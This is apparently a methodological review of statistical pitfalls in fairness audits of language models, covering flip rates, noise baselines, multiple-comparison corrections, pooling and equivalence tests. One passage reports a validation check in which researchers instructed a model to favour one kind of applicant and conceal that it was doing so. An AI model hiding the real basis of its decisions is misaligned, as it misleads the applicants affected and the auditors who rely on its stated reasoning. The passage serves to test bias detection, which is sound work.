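Across six models the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a tester can't assume that one model's rate applies to another. The two extremes were Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, which are almost the same size. The least stable decision also differed between models. Four of the six were small models running on a laptop, so the range is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

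### Temperature zero and majority voting

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable next word every time, which should remove the variation. It did for three of the four laptop models, while the rate for the fourth, Phi-3 mini, fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tried OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a commercial server, where the rate fell from 10.0% to 2.4%. Temperature controls only the choice among words, and on a shared server the probabilities themselves can shift slightly. The server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

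Temperature zero can also distort the measured effect of a cue. Suppose a task depends on a single yes-or-no choice, and one cue raises the probability of the wrong choice from 45% to 55% while another raises it from 10% to 20%. At the normal setting, each cue raises the error rate by 10 percentage points. At temperature zero the model always picks the more probable answer, so the first cue would change the result every time and the second would never change it.

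Another option is majority voting, in which the tester runs each prompt five times and records the most common result. This cut Claude Haiku's self-disagreement rate from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (interval 18% to 64%). Voting works well when most runs of a task give the same result, but poorly when the results are closely split. If each run has a 10% chance of a flaw, voting reduces self-disagreement from 18% to under 2%, but if the chance is 40%, it only reduces it from 48% to 43%.

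Voting also shrinks the gap the tester wants to measure. If a cue raises the flaw rate from 10% to 20%, the majority result of five runs is flawed 0.9% of the time without the cue and 5.8% with it, so the gap falls from ten points to about five. Users experience the ten-point gap, because they get only one reply. Averaging the five results instead reduces the noise without shrinking the gap.

### Why counting flips is a poor test

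Many fairness audits report a *flip rate*, the share of tasks on which the result changes when the group cue changes. A flip is a discordant pair, whichever version came out worse. Identical prompts also produce flips, at a rate called the self-disagreement rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues show algebraically why subtracting this rate from the flip rate is a poor way to estimate the effect of the cue.

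Let p be the probability of a flaw on a task without the cue, and q the probability with it. The result flips if exactly one of the two responses is flawed, which has probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The self-disagreement rates of the two versions are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), and their average is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (q − p)². Therefore:

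expected flip rate = average self-disagreement rate + (q − p)²

The expected flip rate exceeds the average of the two self-disagreement rates by only the square of the cue's effect on the flaw rate. If the cue doubles the flaw rate from 10% to 20%, the self-disagreement rates are 18% and 32%, which average 25%, and the expected flip rate is 26%, just one point higher.

If every task had these probabilities, distinguishing a flip rate of 26% from one of 25% with 80% power would take about 30,000 pairs with the cue changed and as many with nothing changed. But with the paired formula, which uses the direction of each flip, about 200 tasks are enough to detect the same effect.

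Testers can also go wrong by measuring self-disagreement only without the cue. In this example, they would compare 26% with 18% and overstate the excess. On tasks that the model usually fails, they would understate it instead. If the cue raises the flaw rate from 90% to 100%, the flip rate is 10%, well below the 18% measured without the cue, even though the cue has made the answers worse.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites the clinical study for the rule that an auditor can't attribute a flip rate to the patient's demographic group if it is below the self-disagreement rate. The rule is right, but as Bellibatlu and colleagues stress, such a flip rate isn't evidence of equal treatment either. It could occur with no demographic effect or with a fairly large one.

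McNemar's test avoids this problem by checking whether the flips favour one side. Instability alone doesn't favour either side, so the test stays valid with a single run per version. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated the test using probabilities they had measured for Claude Haiku. When they raised the probability of a "yes" by ten percentage points in every case, the flip rate was about 12.2%, compared with the 11.5% expected from self-disagreement alone. The exact McNemar test detected the shift in 44% of simulations with 100 cases and 94% of those with 300.

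They then raised the probability in half of the cases and lowered it in the other half. The flip rate barely changed, but McNemar's test now reached significance in only 5% of simulations with 300 cases, the rate expected by chance. This result is correct, because the test looks only for an average gap and the average gap here is zero. A tester who also wants to know whether the cue helps on some tasks and hurts on others needs repeated runs of both versions of each task.

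### Comparing six groups with two runs

A similar mistake arises when an audit covers several groups. For each task, the tester subtracts the lowest score any group received from the highest, then averages this *spread* over the tasks. To estimate the noise, the tester runs the same prompt twice and takes the difference between the two scores. If the spread is more than twice the noise, the model appears to treat the groups differently.

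Two rolled dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1, because six identical dice offer more chances for an extreme number. Comparing the highest and lowest of several user groups exaggerates the gap in the same way. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this exaggeration when no group is treated differently.

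| Groups compared | Spread in scores, relative to two runs | Tasks without a unanimous result, relative to two runs (10% flaw rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

The factors in the middle column are calculated for noise that follows a bell curve. For the 18 user descriptions that Gupta and colleagues compared, the factor would be about 3.2. The last column applies to pass-or-fail results. With a 10% flaw rate, two runs disagree on 18% of tasks, and six runs are not unanimous on 47%.

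Morla and colleagues found this error in their own work. In an earlier draft, they reported a spread across six groups that was about 2.4 times the noise and interpreted it as substantial disparity, but chance alone produces a ratio of 2.25.

The correction uses repeated runs of identical prompts to estimate how much the model's scores vary for each profile, and from that the spread expected across six such runs. The observed spread divided by this expected spread should be about 1 when the model treats the groups alike.

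They applied it to 7,909 decisions by four models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. The models assessed fictional job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile appeared under six kinds of name, signalling a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, while others asked for step-by-step reasoning or a simulated panel discussion.

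Of 40 combinations of model, subject and prompt, 32 had an uncorrected ratio above 1, and 10 had a corrected ratio above 1. The main analysis covers 34 combinations, 11 of which varied too little between runs for a usable ratio. The other 23 had a median ratio of 0.88. Eleven of those 23 ratios were reliably below 1, even though chance alone should give about 1. The noise estimate may be too high in those cases, which would make a small disparity harder to detect.

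Like the flip rate, the spread ignores which group scored higher, so Morla and colleagues add a *randomization test*. If names don't matter, the six scores for one job applicant could have landed on the six names in any order. The test shuffles the names within each applicant's set of scores, calculates each group's average score, and records the difference between the highest and lowest averages. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. Choosing the highest and lowest of six averages exaggerates the shuffled differences too, so the test needs no correction for it. The within-applicant spread would be useless in this test, because shuffling the names can't change an applicant's highest or lowest score.

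The two methods picked out different combinations. Two combinations, both involving Llama, had a spread reliably above the noise, but the randomization test found no consistent order among the groups. Four others had a consistent order, which remained significant after correction for the 34 tests, but their spread was not reliably above the noise. All four concerned hiring, two with Sonnet and one each with Fable and Llama. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, and names signalling white men scored lowest.

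The randomization test is the more relevant of the two because a quality gap is a consistent disadvantage. Its result is still fragile, since none of the four combinations was significant on the original twelve applicants alone. The test also doesn't establish which group is treated differently, only that some difference exists. With five names per group, a few names that happened to get worse results could also look like a group effect.

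### Control cues

Rerunning the same prompt shows how much the results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this as a null test of its whole procedure. Kaplan asked 40 versions of two models the same 180 questions about self-interest twice, then compared each version's two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference was zero, but the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about three percentage points, which is as large as the beekeepers' gap. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, matching the 5% expected by chance.

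A group cue also adds words to the prompt, and almost any change of wording can alter a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, 14.1% changed. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like sensitivity to gender.

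A *control cue* is a change that resembles the group cue but should not matter. The model's response to the control cue, rather than to an unchanged prompt, serves as the baseline. As control cues, Yang and colleagues use either paraphrases that alter about the same share of the text as the group cue does or an irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt. When they reanalysed a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant against the new baseline. In a replication of a study of race and pain treatment, a control produced a matching effect for four of the five significant differences. The method still found clear gender bias on a task in which models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

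If the model's answers vary at random and the paraphrases had no effect of their own, the identity for flip rates implies that an excess of 0.8 points is about what a nine-point shift on every question would add. The similar flip rates therefore don't rule out a gender effect. Yang and colleagues recommend other measures, such as the change in the probability the model assigns to each answer, and a regression where the direction matters.

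Bellibatlu and colleagues use more specific controls. One replaces the group cue with the patient's eye colour, a personal detail with no medical relevance. Another replaces it with an invented nationality of the same number of words, because some group names are rare in ordinary text and a model may react to the rarity. In a small pilot, eye colour changed 2 of 24 decisions and the invented nationality changed 1. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, changed 6, only one more than changed when the model was given the original description again.

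Even that comparison was flawed, because a control is useful only if the tester handles it exactly like the group cue. The model had declined one of the baseline prompts, and the researchers had reissued it with extra explanation, so two of the six decisions had a different prompt in the baseline. Bellibatlu and colleagues claim no disparity from the pilot.

Studies also need to control for prompt length. In an early version of their design, the researchers added a phrase about language only for patients with limited English, which made those prompts longer. They now state every patient's English proficiency. Morla and colleagues had the same concern about the instruction to reason step by step, because it lengthens the prompt. They wrote another instruction of nearly the same length that did not ask for reasoning. The corrected ratios stayed in the same range, so they found no sign that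 length accounted for the results of their comparison between prompts.

In the beekeepers' test, the tester could add a third version of each task stating that the client's office has green carpets, and a fourth naming an association with an invented word in place of "beekeepers". The tester would then test the flaw rate with the beekeepers minus the flaw rate with each control, task by task. Several wordings of each cue are better than one. The pain-management audit similarly used two names per group so that the quirks of one name would not be mistaken for an effect of race.

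### What the usual standard error leaves out

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), as cited by Kaplan, finds that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct confidence intervals are 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones. The usual calculation counts the variation between test items, or only the variation between repeated runs. It leaves out variation caused by the prompt's wording, the temperature and the choice of model grader, as well as interactions, such as when two graders are equally strict overall but disagree about particular responses.

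To measure these sources of variation, Messing had three model graders judge the safety of 141 responses, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions, for 50,760 judgements in all. Disagreement between the graders accounted for about 44% of the total variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The usual standard error was 43% too small. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, it was 57% too small, but there the corrected standard error also includes differences between the models tested, which don't matter in an audit of a single model.

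Adding test items doesn't reduce the error that comes from using one grader and one wording. Messing simulated a tester who compared chatbot answers this way. With 2,000 comparisons, the tester's 95% intervals contained the average result across all graders and wordings only 78% of the time. More comparisons narrowed the interval, but around the result for that one grader and wording. Intervals based only on reruns are narrower still, and Messing advises readers to treat them as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

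Testers can't apply the 40% to 60% directly as a correction to a quality gap, because Messing studied scores for single models, and in a paired test some of the missing variation cancels. For example, a strict grader marks down both versions of a task, and a confusing instruction affects both. Variation that depends on the cue doesn't cancel, such as when one grader reacts to traces of the group in the response and another doesn't. Messing's breakdown doesn't cover interactions between the grader and the model under test.

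Kaplan's paired comparisons suggest a smaller role for the grader. It contributed 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the tested models. But he estimated the grader's share by having the same grader score the same replies twice, which measures how consistent that grader is and not how much the result would change with a different one. To measure that, a tester has to compare the gaps found by at least two graders.

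Results can also depend on when and where a model runs. When Kaplan ran an unchanged model on different servers, its results varied by up to about three points, and companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. If a tester runs all the tasks without the cue on Monday and all those with it on Tuesday, any change in the server or model between the two days becomes part of the measured gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the task versions in random order and recording the time of every run.

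## How should results be read when many groups and organisations are tested at once?

If a tester compares 100 groups with a baseline and the model serves all of them equally well, about five comparisons will still be significant at the 5% level. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none will be significant is under 1%. These false positives would have the smallest p-values, so they would look like the audit's main findings.

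Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce false findings by lowering the p-value threshold. Some limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false finding among all the comparisons. Others limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

### Three corrections applied to ten results

A tester compares ten groups with a baseline and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Five are below 0.05. Each correction sets its own limits:

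| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
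| 9 | 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For ten tests, the threshold is 0.005, and one finding meets it. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the ten tests' individual false-positive probabilities, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% however the tests are related.

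*Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Here the third one does, so there are two findings. The limit can rise after the first finding because, if that finding is correct, at most nine groups have no gap. If it is false, an error has already occurred, and later errors don't change whether there was at least one. Holm's method therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never produces fewer findings.

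The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method limits the false discovery rate. Each p-value's limit is its rank times 0.05/10. The tester finds the last row in which the p-value is within its limit, and counts that row and every row above it as findings. Here that is the fourth row, so there are four findings. If the second and third p-values had both been 0.012, the second would have exceeded its limit but still counted, because the fourth row passes.

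Ten tests with no real gaps would produce an average of 0.13 p-values below 0.013. Four p-values are that small, so about 3% of those findings should be false. Raising the cutoff to 0.03 gives five findings, with 0.3 expected to be false. That is 6%, which is over the limit.

The 5% is an average over many audits and doesn't describe these four findings. It also assumes the tests are independent or related in certain ways. When no group has a gap, every finding is false, so the method has at most a 5% chance of producing any finding. It is more lenient than Holm's method only when some gaps are real.

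### What correction costs

A stricter threshold requires a larger sample. At 80% power, Bonferroni correction multiplies the sample needed per group by about 1.7 for 10 groups, 2.4 for 100 and 3.1 for 1,000. The table applies these multipliers to a paired test for a two-point gap when 10% of pairs are discordant. The total includes one shared set of baseline responses.

| Groups | Threshold for p | Tasks per group | Total responses | Power with only 1,950 tasks |
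|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1,950 | 3,900 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 3,310 | 36,500 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 4,650 | 470,000 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 5,970 | 6 million | 10% |

Most of the increase in total sample size comes from the number of groups, not from the correction for multiple comparisons. Going from 100 groups to 1,000 raises the sample needed per group by less than a third, but raises the total nearly thirteenfold.

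Correction for multiple comparisons is not usually why an audit of small groups finds nothing. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compares a content-moderation system's errors across languages. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items whose language it couldn't identify and 4 of 46 in English, a gap of eight points. None of the six comparisons was significant, with or without Holm's correction. The power to detect a gap that size was about 11%, and 80% power would have required a gap of roughly 36 to 41 points.

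### Screening and public accusation

Which correction to use depends on what happens after a finding. Suppose 10 of 100 groups have a real two-point gap, the other 90 have none, and the tester gives each group 1,950 tasks. On average, the audit would produce roughly these results:

| Rule | Real gaps found | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 20% | 6.5 | 1.4 |
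| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Bonferroni | 2.5 | 0.05 |

A developer screening a model before release will follow up every finding with another test. A false lead wastes some computing time, but a missed gap will probably reach users, so a false discovery rate of 20% is reasonable. The family-wise error rate is the better standard for a journalist or regulator who plans to state publicly that a model writes worse code for a particular organisation, because one false accusation can damage the developer and mislead the organisation. Ideally, a second test on new tasks would follow.

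### What counts as one family of tests

Audits often cross groups with other factors. Twenty groups, three outcomes (correctness, security and completeness), five kinds of task and four models make 1,200 comparisons, of which about 60 would be significant by chance. A tester could correct separately within each combination of outcome, task and model, which gives 60 families of 20 tests. Each family then has a 5% chance of at least one false finding, but the chance of at least one across all 60 families is 95% if they are independent.

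Applying Benjamini-Hochberg to each family separately doesn't solve this problem. The procedure limits the average share of findings that are false, and families with no findings count as zero in that average. If no gap is real, about three of the 60 families will still have findings, and all of those findings will be false.

No formula defines the family of tests to correct together, but a workable rule is to include every test that could have led to the same claim, even those the tester ran but didn't report. An organisation that asks in advance for a test of its own name needs no correction for other names. If a tester tries 100 names and publishes the worst result, the family is all 100. For the claim that a model serves some group worse on some outcome, the family is every group and outcome tested on that model.

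The best way to keep the family of tests small is to choose the tests in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, fixed their primary test before sending 40,726 requests to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant. An insensitive test does not by itself explain this result, because they also planted disparities of known size and their method recovered them.

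Comparing every pair among 20 groups takes 190 tests, while comparing each group with one common target takes 20. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a common target, often the population average, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to decide which groups to flag. Its method can also test whether a gap exceeds a set tolerance instead of zero, which avoids flagging real but trivial gaps.

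When a large family of tests is unavoidable, the tester can use a *hierarchical* procedure, which might first test whether groups differ at all on each model, then compare individual groups only on models where that test finds a difference. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* recommends this approach for future studies. It corrects its tests of individual words within each comparison, but not across nine subject areas and several models and metrics, so it treats patterns across subject areas as descriptive.

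None of these corrections helps if the p-values are wrong because the tester counted clustered results as independent. In an audit with about two billion data points, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the results for each named entity before testing.

### Comparisons that share a baseline

Comparisons of several groups with the same baseline responses are not independent, because a baseline run that scores well by chance makes every group look worse. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with six pairwise comparisons among four models that answer the same questions. If the models do not really differ, the chance of at least one false finding is 26% for six independent tests, but it was about 19% in a simulation with shared questions.

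Gupta and colleagues calculated a 60% chance of at least one false finding across their 18 user descriptions, which also assumes the comparisons are independent. But all 18 shared one run of the neutral prompt. If each run is equally noisy, any two comparisons have a correlation of about 0.5, and the chance of at least one false finding falls to about 40%. The expected number of false findings is still 0.9, so when any occur, there are more of them on average.

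If there were no real gaps and the 18 tests were independent, eight or more p-values below 0.05 would occur in about one in a million audits. With the shared baseline, this would happen in about one in 70. The eight that were found are therefore still some evidence against equal treatment, but far weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent.

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid for dependent tests, although they are somewhat stricter than necessary. A shuffling method called *max-T* accounts for the dependence. The tester shuffles each task's results among the baseline and all the groups, then recalculates every gap and records the largest. After thousands of shuffles, an observed gap counts as a finding if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

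Running the baseline more than once per task also reduces the number of tasks needed, and it adds few responses per task when many groups share the baseline. In the example with 100 groups, if all the discordance comes from run-to-run variation, ten baseline runs per task would cut the number of tasks from 4,650 to about 2,560 and the total number of responses from 470,000 to about 280,000. A single unusually good baseline run would also affect the results much less.

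### An automated search for cues

A tester who doesn't know which cues matter may search for them, for instance by trying hundreds of politically sensitive terms. The tester then needs new responses to test any pattern the search suggests, as with a search for vulnerable kinds of task.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated such a search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* and kept its steps separate. Seven models made yes-or-no decisions on job, loan and university applications, and the researchers looked for details that changed the decision but that the model didn't cite in its written reasoning. They didn't study the quality of answers, though they note that the method would work with a quality score.

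For each kind of application, OpenAI's o3 read 30 examples and proposed cues, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It was not given the tested model's decisions, so chance patterns in them couldn't influence its proposals. Another model then wrote two versions of each application, one that strengthened the cue and one that weakened or reversed it. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed cues because the edits had also changed something else. The researchers also dropped any cue that appeared as a reason in more than 30% of the tested model's answers.

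They tested the remaining cues with McNemar's test and a Bonferroni correction. With 30 to 190 cues per model, the threshold for p was between 0.0003 and 0.0016. To use fewer responses, they started with about 200 applications and roughly doubled the number at each stage.

Checking the results at every stage creates another multiple-comparisons problem, since five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold raise the false-positive rate to about 14%. Arcuschin and colleagues used the *O'Brien-Fleming* rule, which makes early thresholds much stricter. If t is the share of the data collected so far and z is the final critical value, the critical value at that stage is z/√t. With 100 cues, the final p-value threshold stays at 0.0005 (z = 3.48), but stopping halfway requires a critical value of 4.92, or a p-value below about one in a million.

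They also dropped a cue when its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. Dropped cues still counted in the Bonferroni correction, because otherwise the tester could loosen the threshold by discarding failures. Early stopping reduced the number of responses needed by about a third.

The search found 52 effects, using 766 to 2,500 pairs of applications per cue. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minority applicants. This consistency is good evidence that at least many of the effects are real, because chance alone would have produced effects in both directions. Other cues included fluency in Spanish for a job that didn't require it, and formal language in a loan application.

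Only 67% of the published 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, even though every effect passed a much stricter threshold. This is because the significance tests used the pairing, while the researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti-Caffo method, which treats the two versions as separate groups. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often for minority applicants, with a published interval of 2.7 to 9.3. The p-value from the paired test implies a narrower interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6.

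Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether the search could find hidden preferences by instructing a model to always approve one kind of applicant, always reject the other, and conceal that it was doing so. The search detected 85% of these cases, always in the right direction. The check doesn't show how well the search detects gaps of a few points, because the preferences it tested were so extreme.

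### Why detected gaps tend to be too large

Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that they could detect effects of 4 to 5 points with 80% power, but the effects they found averaged 3.4 points. Their estimate assumes that 20% of pairs are discordant, the top of the range they observed. At 10%, the detectable effect with 1,600 pairs would be about 3.3 points. Even then, the search would often miss effects as small as many of those reported. A test that usually misses an effect detects it mainly when chance has made it look larger.

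Suppose the tester has 1,600 pairs per cue, 10% discordance and 100 cues. A measured gap has to reach 2.75 points to be significant after Bonferroni correction. The true size then affects how often the tester detects a gap much more than it affects how large the detected gap looks:

| True gap | Chance of detection | Average measured gap when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% | 3.0 points |
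| 2 points | 17% | 3.2 points |
| 3 points | 62% | 3.5 points |
| 4 points | 94% | 4.1 points |

An average of 3.4 points among detected effects could therefore come from true effects of three points, or from a larger number of smaller ones. Early stopping also inflates the measured effects, because a test stops early when the measured gap happens to be high. Of the 27 effects that Arcuschin and colleagues list with intervals, 24 come from tests that stopped early.

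They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, arguing that the strict thresholds suppress borderline detections. That argument holds for the number of effects, since a strict threshold misses some real ones, but not for their size, because the effects that pass are the ones most likely to be overestimated. This overestimation is smallest for effects far above the threshold, such as Claude's six points.

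They retested nine cues from the hiring task on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, using three new sets of edits for each cue. The four cues that had been significant in the search had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the other five averaged 2.0. The main results list those four effects for other models, so the retest doesn't directly measure overestimation. But it does show that a cue's absence from a list of findings is poor evidence that its effect is smaller than the effects on the list.

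The remedy is to retest the surviving cues on tasks not used in the search, with new baseline responses, and to report the gaps from this second test. If 20 of 1,000 cues survive, the second test needs a correction for only 20.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show in *Measurement Under Selection* how much an estimate can change on held-out questions. They looked for properties of questions that made Claude Haiku 4.5 more or less likely to answer wrongly. In one set of documents, the model's error rate was 36 points lower when the text contained many names and similar phrases. The p-value was 0.008 before a Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment for 34 candidate properties and 0.28 after it. On the held-out questions, the difference was 5 points.

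### Partial pooling

When fresh data are too expensive, the tester can correct for overestimation by *partial pooling*, which moves each group's measured gap towards the average of all groups. The noisier the measurement, the further it moves. Statisticians also call such estimates hierarchical or empirical Bayes estimates. In the simplest version:

pooled gap = w × measured gap + (1 − w) × average gap

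w = variance of the true gaps / (variance of the true gaps + squared standard error)

Suppose the measured gaps for 20 groups have a mean of 1 point and a variance of 5, and each gap has a standard error of 2 points. Noise contributes 2² = 4 of that variance, so the true gaps have a variance of about 1. The weight w is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and a group with a measured gap of 4 points gets a pooled estimate of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 points. If that group's standard error were 0.5 points instead, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 3.4 points.

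Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, and they make it less likely that the group with the noisiest data tops the list. They don't replace a significance test, because a pooled gap of 1.6 points may still be compatible with zero. Pooling also assumes that the groups are comparable enough for their average to be informative, so an audit that mixes nationalities, companies and hobbies might need a separate average for each category.

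### An audit that named employers

Labour economists have faced the same choices when deciding which companies to name. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies, for up to 125 jobs at each. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the gap varied considerably between companies.

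The number of companies that appear to discriminate depends heavily on the rule used to identify them. The last two rows apply the standard methods to the p-values that Kline and colleagues published.

| Rule | Companies |
|---|---|
| p below 0.05, no correction | 31 |
| False discovery rate of 5%, using the estimated share of companies with no gap | 23 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 15 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 2 |

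Kline and colleagues used the second rule. Companies with no gap should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those with real gaps mostly have small ones. From the number of p-values above 0.55, the researchers estimated that at most 39% of the companies had no gap. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is stricter because it is in effect calculated as if no company had a gap, which raises the expected number of false findings. With the 39% estimate, about one of the 23 findings should be false.

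These tests are one-sided and can detect only discrimination against Black applicants. With two-sided tests, the same rule identifies 8 companies. An audit of a language model usually needs two-sided tests, because a group cue might improve or worsen the answers.

Pooling reduced the largest gaps. For the three companies with the smallest p-values, the estimates fell from 9.5 to 8.4 points, from 5.1 to 3.5, and from 7.4 to 4.9. The method was more flexible than the simple formula, which would have reduced the first gap to less than 6 points. The simple formula works best when true gaps follow a bell curve, but the data suggested that a few companies discriminate much more than the rest. The estimate for an extreme case can therefore depend on what the tester assumes about the other cases.

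According to Kline and colleagues, an investigator with limited resources should select companies by false discovery rate to avoid investigating innocent ones, or by pooled estimate to find the largest gaps. The choice made little difference in their data. The 23 companies selected by false discovery rate accounted for about 37% of the replies lost to discrimination, and selecting the same number by pooled estimate would have added only about 4%.

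The 2022 study withheld the companies' names. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) published them for 97 employers. It ranks the companies and also gives them coarse grades, which are more reliable than the exact ranks. As a rule, one company gets a worse grade than another only if the data make that order at least 80% probable. This produced three grades, with two companies (Genuine Parts and AutoNation) receiving the worst, fourteen the best, and the other 81 the middle grade. The researchers expect the grades to put about 4% of all pairs in the wrong order, compared with 27% for the full ranking. They state that the grades are not a legal assessment.

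A second version of the report card shows the risk of pooling when companies are named. It moved each estimate towards the average for the company's industry, which raised the number of companies with the worst grade from two to nine. One of the nine was Disney, although its measured gap favoured Black applicants by about 12%, with a standard error of about 24%. Most of the Disney jobs in the sample were in shops, and other retailers in its category had large gaps. Industry pooling may improve accuracy on average, but a company could fairly object to a grade based mainly on how its competitors behaved. An audit that names organisations should therefore publish each one's own result and standard error beside the pooled estimate.

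### Decoys

A tester can also set the threshold by measuring how often meaningless comparisons produce large gaps. Repantis and colleagues built a procedure called JANUS on this idea. It shuffles the labels for a property of the questions, such as their length, so that "long" and "short" no longer match the real lengths. The shuffled property is a *decoy*, and any difference in error rate between its two groups is due to chance.

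Suppose there are 40 real properties and 200 decoys. If 5 decoys show a difference of at least 20 points, about 40 × 5/200 = 1 real property should do so by chance. If 10 real properties pass the same threshold, the estimated share of false findings is 10%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share within 10%, then uses held-back questions to check the properties that passed. On those questions, the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 points.

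JANUS and Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% selected the same six properties in a test with deliberately planted difficulties, and neither selected any on two public benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. Before the check on held-back questions, JANUS wrongly selected at least one property in 10% to 23% of these simulations, compared with 5% to 7% for Benjamini-Hochberg. In the worst case, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate from about 23% to 10%.

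JANUS also had little power on small samples. With 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 points in at most 10% of simulations, and 80% power required a difference of 36 to 47 points. Shuffled decoys therefore offer no clear advantage over standard corrections when the tester can calculate valid p-values.

Control cues could work better than shuffling as decoys in an audit of group cues. Shuffling reproduces only random variation, while a control cue, such as a sentence about green carpets, also shows how much the model reacts to irrelevant wording. Vohra and Ravikiran used a hobby as a control cue, and the models rated two otherwise identical applications equally whether they differed in race or in hobby. With many control cues, a tester could apply the same calculation as JANUS and count how many of them produce a gap as large as the group cues do. This requires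 many more responses than shuffling, because each control cue needs as many as a group cue.

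## When can a test show that there is no meaningful gap?

A non-significant result, such as the beekeepers' p-value of 0.21, is not evidence of equal treatment. If it were, a developer could pass any audit by testing very few tasks.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof by starting from the null hypothesis that a meaningful gap exists, which the tester needs enough data to reject.

### Fixing a margin

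The tester fixes the *equivalence margin*, the largest gap that is too small to matter, before the test and afterwards calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured value. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, and each has a 5% error rate. A model whose true gap equals the margin therefore passes at most about 5% of the time.

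With a margin of two points either way, the possible results look like this:

| Measured gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | −0.6 to 1.2 | No meaningful gap |
| 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.8 | A real gap, but too small to matter |
| 2.5 | 1.0 to 4.0 | A real gap that may or may not matter |
| 4.0 | 3.0 to 5.0 | A meaningful gap |
| 3.0 (the beekeepers) | −0.3 to 6.3 | Undecided |

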